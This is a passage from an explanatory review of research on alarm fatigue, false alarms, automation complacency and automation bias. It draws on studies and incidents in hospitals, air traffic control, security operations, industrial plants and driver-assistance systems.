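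The same group also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent. They had no need to look at the gauge then, because their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms undermine trust in an alarm's silence as well as in its sound, and that they do more harm than misses. The gauge data support this conclusion, but on the tracking task the two imperfect alarms did not differ significantly, with only seven or eight people in each group. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced trust in an alarm's silence. Their students' trust in a green light depended on how often the green light was wrong.

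Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments of this kind in 2007 and proposed, as a rule of thumb, that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012). Using 12 studies, they put the threshold at 65%, but the 95% confidence interval, from 39% to 72%, is too wide to settle a design question.

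A bigger problem is that the 70% rule counts how often the aid is right about all events, including the harmless ones it correctly leaves alone. When real problems are rare, almost any detector passes. The detector in the 10,000-event example is right 95% of the time, although 98% of its alerts are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a program that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. It passed the threshold if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly left alone, and failed if they counted none. They also looked for a cutoff in precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which means more to the person answering them, but could not find one. The 70% rule is probably a fair summary of experiments in which failures are common, but I see no way to apply it to a hospital monitor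 or an intrusion detector.

### Air traffic controllers who did not ignore alerts

Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to disregard true ones. In air traffic control, a conflict alert warns controllers that two aircraft on their radar are about to come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases in which aircraft came too close. Controllers had often begun to deal with a conflict before the alert came on.

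This is probably because controllers have the radar picture in front of them and are already looking for conflicts, so the alert serves as a second check. This fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which easy access to the underlying data nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. But about half of these alerts were true, a much higher share than in most hospitals. Other air traffic warnings are worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route control were nuisance alerts.

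*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case in part of West Africa's upper airspace, where experts reviewed every short-term conflict alert over 11 months and judged 313 of 315 to be false. Controllers received only about one alert a day, which is hardly enough to overload them. Measuring their responses to true alerts would therefore be an unusually clean test of whether people learn to disregard alerts that are usually false, but with only two true alerts in 11 months, the test would require a simulator.

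### Alarms and reminders in hospitals

In 2010 a monitored patient at a well-known American medical centre died after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the unit staff recalled hearing. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted the alarms that staff are exposed to. They recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013.

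In a study by Drew and colleagues, patient monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for serious heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% marked episodes too short to treat. The researchers attributed the excess to badly chosen settings, patients with persistent conditions that kept setting off the same alarm, and software that used too few of the available electrical signals from the heart.

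In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action, and on an ordinary ward 99% needed none. The more of these needless alarms there had been in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. This is the most direct field evidence that needless alarms slow people down, but it doesn't establish why. Dozens of alarms in two hours take time to deal with, and a nurse may also correctly infer from them that the child keeps kicking a sensor loose.

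In a larger 2017 study, the same group filmed 100 nurses and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 0.5% needed action. The typical response took about 10 minutes. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for nurses with two or more, which suggests that workload matters. Nurses responded in 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention and in 10.7 if not. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm, and they were slower when a family member was at the bedside. Nurses who had stopped hearing alarms would not vary their responses in this way. But responses also became about 15% slower with each hour of the shift, which seems much more like ordinary fatigue or learned disregard.

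Doctors get alerts too, from the software they use to keep records and write prescriptions. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation, using three and a half years of data from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The data included 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and less than 1% of the warnings.

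Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If this held exactly, going from three reminders to four would slightly reduce the total accepted, because four reminders at 70% of the earlier acceptance rate are equivalent to 2.8 at the full rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one the same clinician had received about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference.

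Ancker and colleagues expected desensitisation to appear as a gradual decline in responses after a new reminder came into use, but they found no such decline for the six new reminders they followed. They cite one earlier study that did, in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders is a small sample, so I think the question is still open.

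Ancker and colleagues treat repeated reminders as an extra burden on attention, but their finding about repeats has another possible explanation. A doctor who has already decided against a reminder usually has the same reason to dismiss it the next time, even without fatigue. The study also compared clinicians with one another rather than experimentally changing the number of reminders, so clinicians who get many per visit may simply be getting less relevant ones.

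Some hospital staff also distinguish between alert fatigue and ignoring alerts they don't find useful. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one said that because the record system's alerts were not effective, staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Counting ignored alerts would still make such a person look fatigued.

### Security alerts

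Security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, have even lower base rates than hospitals. Most of the evidence on whether analysts learn to ignore alerts, as Axelsson expected, comes from what analysts say about their work. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). For many of the alerts that practitioners complained about, the detector had correctly recognised the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour was legitimate, such as an administrator running a scan. A better scan detector would not remove these alerts, because only someone who knows the organisation can tell that the scan was allowed.

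Layman and Roden ran one of the few controlled experiments, published in 2023 as *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*. Participants classified simulated alerts as real or false. The share of false alerts was 50% for one group and 86% for the other. The group with more false alerts took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alerts it called real that were real) was 47% lower. Both groups found a similar share of the real attacks.

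Most or all of the drop in precision may simply reflect the larger share of false alerts in the second group. Suppose an analyst recognises 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepts 20% of false alerts under both conditions. Their precision would be 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, although their behaviour had not changed. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that false alerts make analysts careless. It does support the idea that false alerts slow analysts down, and in a real centre with a growing queue, slower work leaves alerts unread. A single session can't show how six months of frequent false alerts would affect an analyst.

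### Milford Haven and alarm floods

Alarms can also arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, even if most are accurate. This is called an alarm flood. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. The operators tried to steady the plant for about five hours. Then some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe in the system that burns off waste gas, and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and the repairs cost about £48 million.

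Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, on average one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out its cause and respond in that time. The plant's designers had also given high priority to 87% of the alarms, so the operators could learn almost nothing from an alarm's priority. The displays gave no overview of the process, and the operators kept treating symptoms in separate units without seeing that liquid was building up between those units.

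One fault in a connected plant sets off alarms in many places, and each may accurately reflect a temperature or a level. The cry-wolf effect and a reasonable choice to ignore alarms therefore explain little here. Making every alarm more accurate would still leave too many of them. The operators needed fewer alarms per fault, for instance from a display that groups related alarms or a system that suppresses those that follow from another alarm.

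Two industrial standards set limits on alarm rates. Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published ISA-18.2 in 2009. In steady operation, about one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and under ISA-18.2 about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and the Milford Haven operators received about ten every 24 seconds.

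An intensive care nurse covering two of the beds that Drew and colleagues recorded would hear roughly 16 alarms an hour, more than the 12 considered manageable under ISA-18.2. The comparison is rough, since a nurse can dismiss many alarms at a glance, while a refinery operator may have to investigate. The limits come mostly from engineering judgement and experience in plants. They are useful targets, but they can't be used to predict how many real problems an operator will miss at a given alarm rate.

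### Cutting the number of alarms

The obvious remedy is to have fewer alarms, and some hospitals have made large cuts. Dandoy and colleagues reported in 2014 that a children's transplant unit had reduced its median from 180 cardiac monitor alarms per patient per day to 40. Staff set alarm limits to suit each child's age, reviewed the limits and replaced the electrodes daily, and took patients off the monitor when they no longer needed it. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that a neonatal unit cut one common type, low-oxygen alarms that resolve by themselves, by 64% without harm to patients.

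Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) describe a more disappointing experience at a 20-bed cardiac and transplant unit in San Antonio, Texas, in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve*. The unit changed the default settings of its cardiac monitors, switched off ten kinds of alarm and retrained its nurses. Over ten weeks the target alarms fell by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319. Because the unit was also busier, alarms per patient fell further, from 88 a day to 59, or about a third.

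The nurses' opinions hardly changed. Of the 24 who answered both surveys, 23 said before and after the change that nuisance alarms disrupted care. The number who said that such alarms reduced trust and led staff to switch alarms off rose from 21 to 22. But the number who said nuisance alarms were frequent fell from 24 to 18.

This project is weak evidence that fewer alarms don't cure alarm fatigue, though people often cite it for that. Sowan and colleagues measured attitudes, not how often or how quickly nurses responded, and a survey of 24 people could detect only a large change. The unit had moved to a new building and acquired new monitors and phones less than three months earlier, and many complaints were about how hard the monitors were to use. Also, most of the alarms eliminated were for extra heartbeats. Blood pressure alarms stayed at about 28,000 and made up more than half of the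 remaining alarms. Nobody measured what share of the remaining alarms needed action. If that share was still tiny, nurses who already distrusted the alarms had no reason to start trusting them.

The successful projects have a similar gap, because they measured the fall in alarms but not whether staff responded better to those that remained. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, and no good estimate of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. One project that did observe behaviour focused on staff rather than devices. After nurses in Iranian intensive care units received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they checked and dealt with properly rose from 39% to 47%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*.

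### Delays, personal limits and graded alarms

The safe way to reduce alarms is to remove those that need no action, and the simplest way to do that is to add a short delay before an alarm sounds. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but staff would have learned about every lasting problem half a minute later. That wait is acceptable for a mild dip in oxygen but not for a stopped heart. Delays also don't always reduce alarms. When the Texas unit had its monitors average oxygen readings over ten seconds, the rate of oxygen alarms stayed at about ten per patient per day.

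Another approach is to fit the alarm limits to the patient, since a heart rate of 125 may be normal for one person and an emergency for another. But busy staff have to make the adjustment. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff had changed the heart-rate limits for only half of the patients, usually after the alarms had become a nuisance and too late to do much good. In Texas, the number of nurses who set limits according to the patient's own vital signs stayed at nine of 24 after the training.

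Delays and limits both decide in advance which alarms a person will never hear. A graded or "likelihood" alarm, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988, keeps the doubtful ones but marks them as doubtful. Applied to the detector in the 10,000-event example, with cuts at the three settings worked out earlier, it would give three grades:

| Grade | Alerts a day | Real problems among them | Precision |
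|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 14 | 4.3 | 30% |
| Possible | 93 | 2.9 | 3% |
| Unlikely | 401 | 1.8 | 0.4% |

With graded alerts, a reviewer who has half an hour can read 14 alerts that contain nearly half of the real problems. Without grading, the reviewer could read 15 random alerts in that time, which would contain a quarter of one real problem on average. Grading also makes matching less tempting, because the alerts no longer all look alike. The detector itself is no better, and reading every alert would still take 17 hours.

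Manzey and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by two of them in which graded alarms significantly improved people's decisions when they had no other information. Wickens and Colcombe were more cautious in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, and called for further research on the benefits. The gain should be smaller where people can easily check each alarm, since checking gives them more information than the grade does.

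A reviewer who gets used to skipping the "unlikely" grade will miss the 1.8 real problems in it every day, just as if a stricter detector had never flagged them. Someone also has to limit how many alarms get the top grade. Every engineer who adds an alarm has a reason to think it is important, and as a result nearly nine in ten alarms in the Milford Haven control room had high priority.

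## Why people check reliable automation less

Alert fatigue comes from systems that alert people too often. People can also miss failures in a reliable system that seldom alerts them, because they gradually stop checking it. Some reduction in checking is sensible, since nobody should spend an hour a day inspecting something that fails once a year. But it is hard to tell a sensible reduction from complacency, and psychologists still disagree about how to do so.

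### Steady automation and busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants did three tasks over four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watched engine gauges that an automatic routine controlled. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge went out of range. The routine usually corrected it, but when it didn't, the participant was supposed to press a key.

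In one experiment, an automated routine corrected 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some people and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. After about 20 minutes, people with the alternating routine caught 82% of the faults it missed, while people whose routine had a constant rate caught 33%.

One of the two steady groups used a routine that missed seven faults in 16. If the two steady groups were the same size, neither can have caught more than 66%, so even the people with poor but steady automation caught fewer than the alternating group. Complacency in this experiment seems to have come at least as much from the automation's steadiness as from its quality.

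The effect was large enough to cancel the advantage of the better routine. That routine left two faults per block for the person to catch, and at a detection rate of 33% the person would miss 1.3. The alternating routine left 4.5 on average, but at a detection rate of 82% the person would miss only 0.8. The 1.3 figure assumes that the 33% average held for people with the better routine. This result doesn't justify installing worse automation, because catching the extra faults takes attention away from flying.

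When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected the routine's failures very well, whether or not its reliability was steady. The failures were therefore easy enough to see. Boredom is also a poor explanation for missing them, because the people with the least to do monitored best. An earlier simulation of air traffic control also found no complacency. People with a computer aid noticed the conflicts it occasionally failed to flag about as well as people without the aid did, but they too had no other task.

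Sixteen faults in ten minutes is far more than most supervisors see, so Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996) tested a single automation failure in a half-hour session. People who also had to track the marker and manage the fuel were less likely to notice it than people who only monitored, and fewer people noticed it when it occurred in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Another experiment from the same laboratory moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, in case people had not been looking in the right place, but they still missed the failures. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

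### Trust and the first failure

People with other work to do have more reason to skip a check, because looking at the gauges takes attention away from that work. Trust also makes checking seem less useful. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered only slowly. Operators tended to use the automatic controls when they trusted them more than they trusted their own ability to run the plant by hand.

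Trust follows reliability only loosely. In a 2017 experiment by Yu and colleagues, trust declined steadily when a system was right 70% of the time but not when it was right 80% or 90%. People who still trust a system that is wrong one time in five may well trust it too much for work in which an error could kill someone.

Before an automated system first fails, its supervisor has seen only successes, which are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If a system has handled 300 cases without error, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without error about one time in 20. At 10,000 events a day, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 failures daily. A supervisor who has seen 300 successes probably feels much safer than this evidence justifies.

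The first failure can abruptly change how people behave. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, followed people as they gained experience with an aid and found that its failures affected them more than its successes did. This helps to explain the result with the alternating routine, whose periods of poor performance repeatedly gave people a reason to check it. It also means that an organisation may learn little about its supervisors' usual vigilance from the weeks just after an incident, when they are likely to be most careful.

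### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. Errors of omission overlap heavily with complacency, while errors of commission are easier to distinguish from it because the person has acted, often against information on the same screen.

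In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who flew a simulator with and without an automated aid. All the students had gauges that they knew were always right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

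Professionals also follow wrong automated advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced readers. These gaps somewhat overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions presumably improved accuracy, but 46% accuracy among very experienced readers is still alarming.

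Insufficient checking accounts for only some of these errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch distinguished three routes to an error of commission. Some people didn't look at all the relevant information. Some looked, saw that it contradicted the aid, and discounted it. Others looked at the contradictory information without taking it in. Requiring people to open the right screen would help only the first group. Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention when a machine is helping them. That seems right for the first and third groups, but discounting contrary evidence looks more like a problem of judgement.

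### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray objected to inferring complacency from missed failures, because a person who checks a reliable system at the best possible rate will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) as writing that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They thought the fault might lie in the design of the system.

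A simple calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that a check costs k, failures happen at a rate of λ, and each undiscovered failure does harm at a rate of h until somebody finds it. With a check every T seconds, a failure goes undiscovered for T/2 on average, so the total cost per second is

cost = k/T + λhT/2

and the cheapest interval is

best T = √(2k / λh)

If a check takes ten seconds from other work and each second of an undiscovered failure wastes five seconds of work, the best interval between checks is two minutes when failures happen once an hour and 20 minutes when they happen once in a hundred hours. A system that is a hundred times as reliable should therefore be checked a tenth as often. Someone who checks every 20 minutes will catch only one in five of the failures that are visible for four minutes, and an experimenter who counted detections would call that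 person complacent.

The formula also gives some support to the view that people can check reliable automation too little. The optimal checking rate falls with the square root of the failure rate. If failures become a hundred times rarer, the optimal rate falls only tenfold, so a person who checked a hundredth as often would be checking far too little. Higher stakes also shorten the optimal interval between checks. Supervisors need to know λ and h to apply the formula, but they rarely know either.

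In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the best checking strategy for a flight task like the one from 1993 and compared it with what people had done in earlier experiments. The best strategy in their model did not depend on the automation's reliability. People using automation whose reliability was high and steady monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency account implies. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Poor detection in that task may therefore be partly due to people still learning how to divide their attention.

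Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin took up Moray's challenge in 2008 by measuring checks directly. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers knew which readings a person had to open to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare the checks each person made with those the task required. People checked too little, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, though not everyone who checked too little made that error.

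Accepting a recommendation without opening the readings needed to confirm it is much better evidence of complacency than missing a gauge. It doesn't fully answer Moray's objection, because the standard used was complete verification of every recommendation, which may be more checking than a good aid warrants when people have other work. Still, someone who skips those readings entirely has not usefully supervised the decision.

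Accident investigators use the word "complacency" much more loosely. Aerossurance reports that a British review of accidents and near misses among railway track workers since 2005 found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In one near miss, a team had walked back from a site with trains running and come to no harm, so they did it again after lunch. Because the label covers so many incidents, it is of little use in deciding what to change.

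### Lost skill and the hardest cases

A supervisor must be able to deal with failures as well as notice them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that automation weakens operators' ability to respond. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, but they leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate, which are usually the hardest. Operators also get less practice, because the automation does the ordinary work that their skill depends on.

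People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so an operator who only watches will know less about it when diagnosing a fault. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later operators would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the most spending on training.

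Automation can also hide a failure. A controller that compensates for a leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and by the time the operator takes over, the plant is already in serious trouble. Tan et al. describe a related case in which a system becomes less reliable without any signal, so the operator has to infer the change from a few scattered errors while continuing to work.

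Bainbridge argued mostly from experience in process control, and later evidence supports part of her argument. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Motor skills may therefore last better than Bainbridge feared, and better than judgement.

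In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall, but if lost skill was responsible, the loss took only a few months.

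### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more a machine does, the better things should go when it works and the worse they should go when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence for it, their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

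Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The four stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more of a stage or takes on later stages. A system that only highlights unusual readings has a low degree of automation, while one that diagnoses the fault and repairs it has a high degree.

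The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by result, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
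| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off looked much sharper in experiments where the more automated system chose the action as well as analysing the information, with correlations of +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This would favour leaving people some part in deciding what to do. But the study-by-study figures suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two papers, both from Manzey's laboratory. A sharp boundary between automating analysis and automating choice is therefore plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

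The rankings also don't show the size of any effect, and in most of the experiments the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the idea with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The operators used a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse, and they scored better on a test of which plant readings mattered at that moment. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

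Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

1. The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. The model concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives wrong instructions.
2. The awareness test asked which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
3. Operators said they felt more out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.
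4. With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
5. The study had no measure of ordinary performance, so it could not test a trade-off between ordinary days and failures.

The first objection seems decisive as far as the lumberjack model is concerned. A working assistant may well help people deal with a broken valve. The nuclear result is still useful, because much of the trouble supervisors face is in the plant, while the automation is working. The same applies to *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), which tested automation for railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

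Jamieson and Skraaning also make a more general objection, which the reply doesn't resolve. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers cannot deduce an operator's performance from averages over laboratory tasks. They would rather study complex work directly and draw principles from it. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's strength in real workplaces is an open question. Settling it will require experiments in which the automation itself fails while experienced crews are using it, at several degrees of automation.

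### Drivers as supervisors

Millions of people now supervise an automated system in their cars without training for it. In what the engineering body SAE International calls Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. This arrangement combines most of the conditions that weaken checking, since the system rarely fails and the driver has a phone within reach. When the system does fail, the driver has only seconds to respond.

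Laboratory experiments also show that supervision gets worse, though for more than one reason. In one simulator experiment, people sat in a partially automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards the car might not handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when there were more events to inspect or hazards could appear in more places. Because they had no competing task, the decline over time was a vigilance decrement rather than the complacency reported in 1993.

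When a car automates some of the driving, drivers who have the choice take on other tasks. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, reviewed studies of how much drivers do on an in-car display. Drivers completed 112% as many tasks with adaptive cruise control as they did when driving manually, and 261% as many with highly automated driving. The effect on what drivers noticed depended on how they used the attention that automation freed. Those asked to look out for objects on the road could notice more than they did without automation, while those who took up other tasks noticed less.

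Short experiments can't show how people's behavior changes as they get used to automation. In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Half of them had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end of the month, those ten drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small and the study recorded no crashes, but the increase is consistent with the laboratory work.

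In the best-documented death, an Uber test vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her previous path each time, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

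The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

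The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for lacking adequate ways to deal with operators' complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and rarely looked at recordings from the camera facing the operator. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

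Moray's objection applies especially strongly here. Watching a video at the wheel was complacent by any definition, but Uber had made one person, with nothing to do on a repetitive route, the only protection against a failure the car would not announce in time. Researchers had known for 25 years that people in this position tend to stop paying attention, and the design made it inevitable that an operator eventually would.

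In January 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration escalated its inquiry into Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Two fatal crashes in 2024 had involved cars that hit stationary vehicles at night. According to the agency, the system was designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid braking for false detections. Ford had in effect chosen a strict detection criterion and relied on drivers to notice the obstacles the system missed, at the speeds where they had the least time to react.

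In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that drove through red lights while their "Full Self-Driving" software was on. It set out to examine, among other things, whether drivers had any warning and enough time to step in. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash to the driver and one third to Tesla. The car was on Autopilot when it killed a woman while the driver reached for a dropped phone.

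### Manual spells, failure training and attention monitoring

One remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this with the three flight tasks in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. All groups monitored the automatic routine poorly for the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the gauges for ten minutes, while in a second group only those who had monitored badly took over. After the routine resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

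The result is encouraging, and it also bears on Moray's objection, because people who were already checking at the best rate would have had little reason to change. The period of manual control may have refreshed their skill, shown them how often faults occurred, or broken the monotony. Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts after the session. Many supervisors could not use the method. A pilot can fly by hand for ten minutes, but an analyst cannot take over from a detector that screens 10,000 events a day. The analyst could instead judge a sample of the events without seeing how the detector classified them.

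Training that includes failures also makes people check somewhat more. In the 2008 Berlin experiment with the diagnostic aid, half of the people encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had encountered the failures checked more afterwards than those who had only been told, but their checks were still incomplete.

The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained people with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. They became better at catching missed alarms, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than before and followed wrong ones just as often. Trainers therefore need to know how a system can fail, so this training, like planted test signals, leaves out failures nobody has thought of.

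Designers can also show people what the automation is doing, so that each check takes less effort. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped nuclear operators when the automation controlled individual components, but they could not repeat the result with automation that carried out whole procedures. A long chain of automated decisions may take more time to understand than a list of opened valves, even when the display is clear.

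Carmakers have relied mostly on warnings. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, examined seven Level 2 systems on sale around 2017. Most judged attention from steering or hands on the wheel, and only Cadillac used a driver-facing camera. Infiniti's system appeared not to react to inattention. Tesla's system had at least five more stages after the first visual warning. Its continuous alarm began 30 seconds after that warning, by which time a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour would have covered more than 900 metres.

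Drivers also learn how the warnings work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. Few warnings escalated, because people responded to the first one. They then took their hands off the wheel again, and did so sooner as the weeks went by. They had learned from the warnings to touch the wheel at intervals, which they could do without watching the road.

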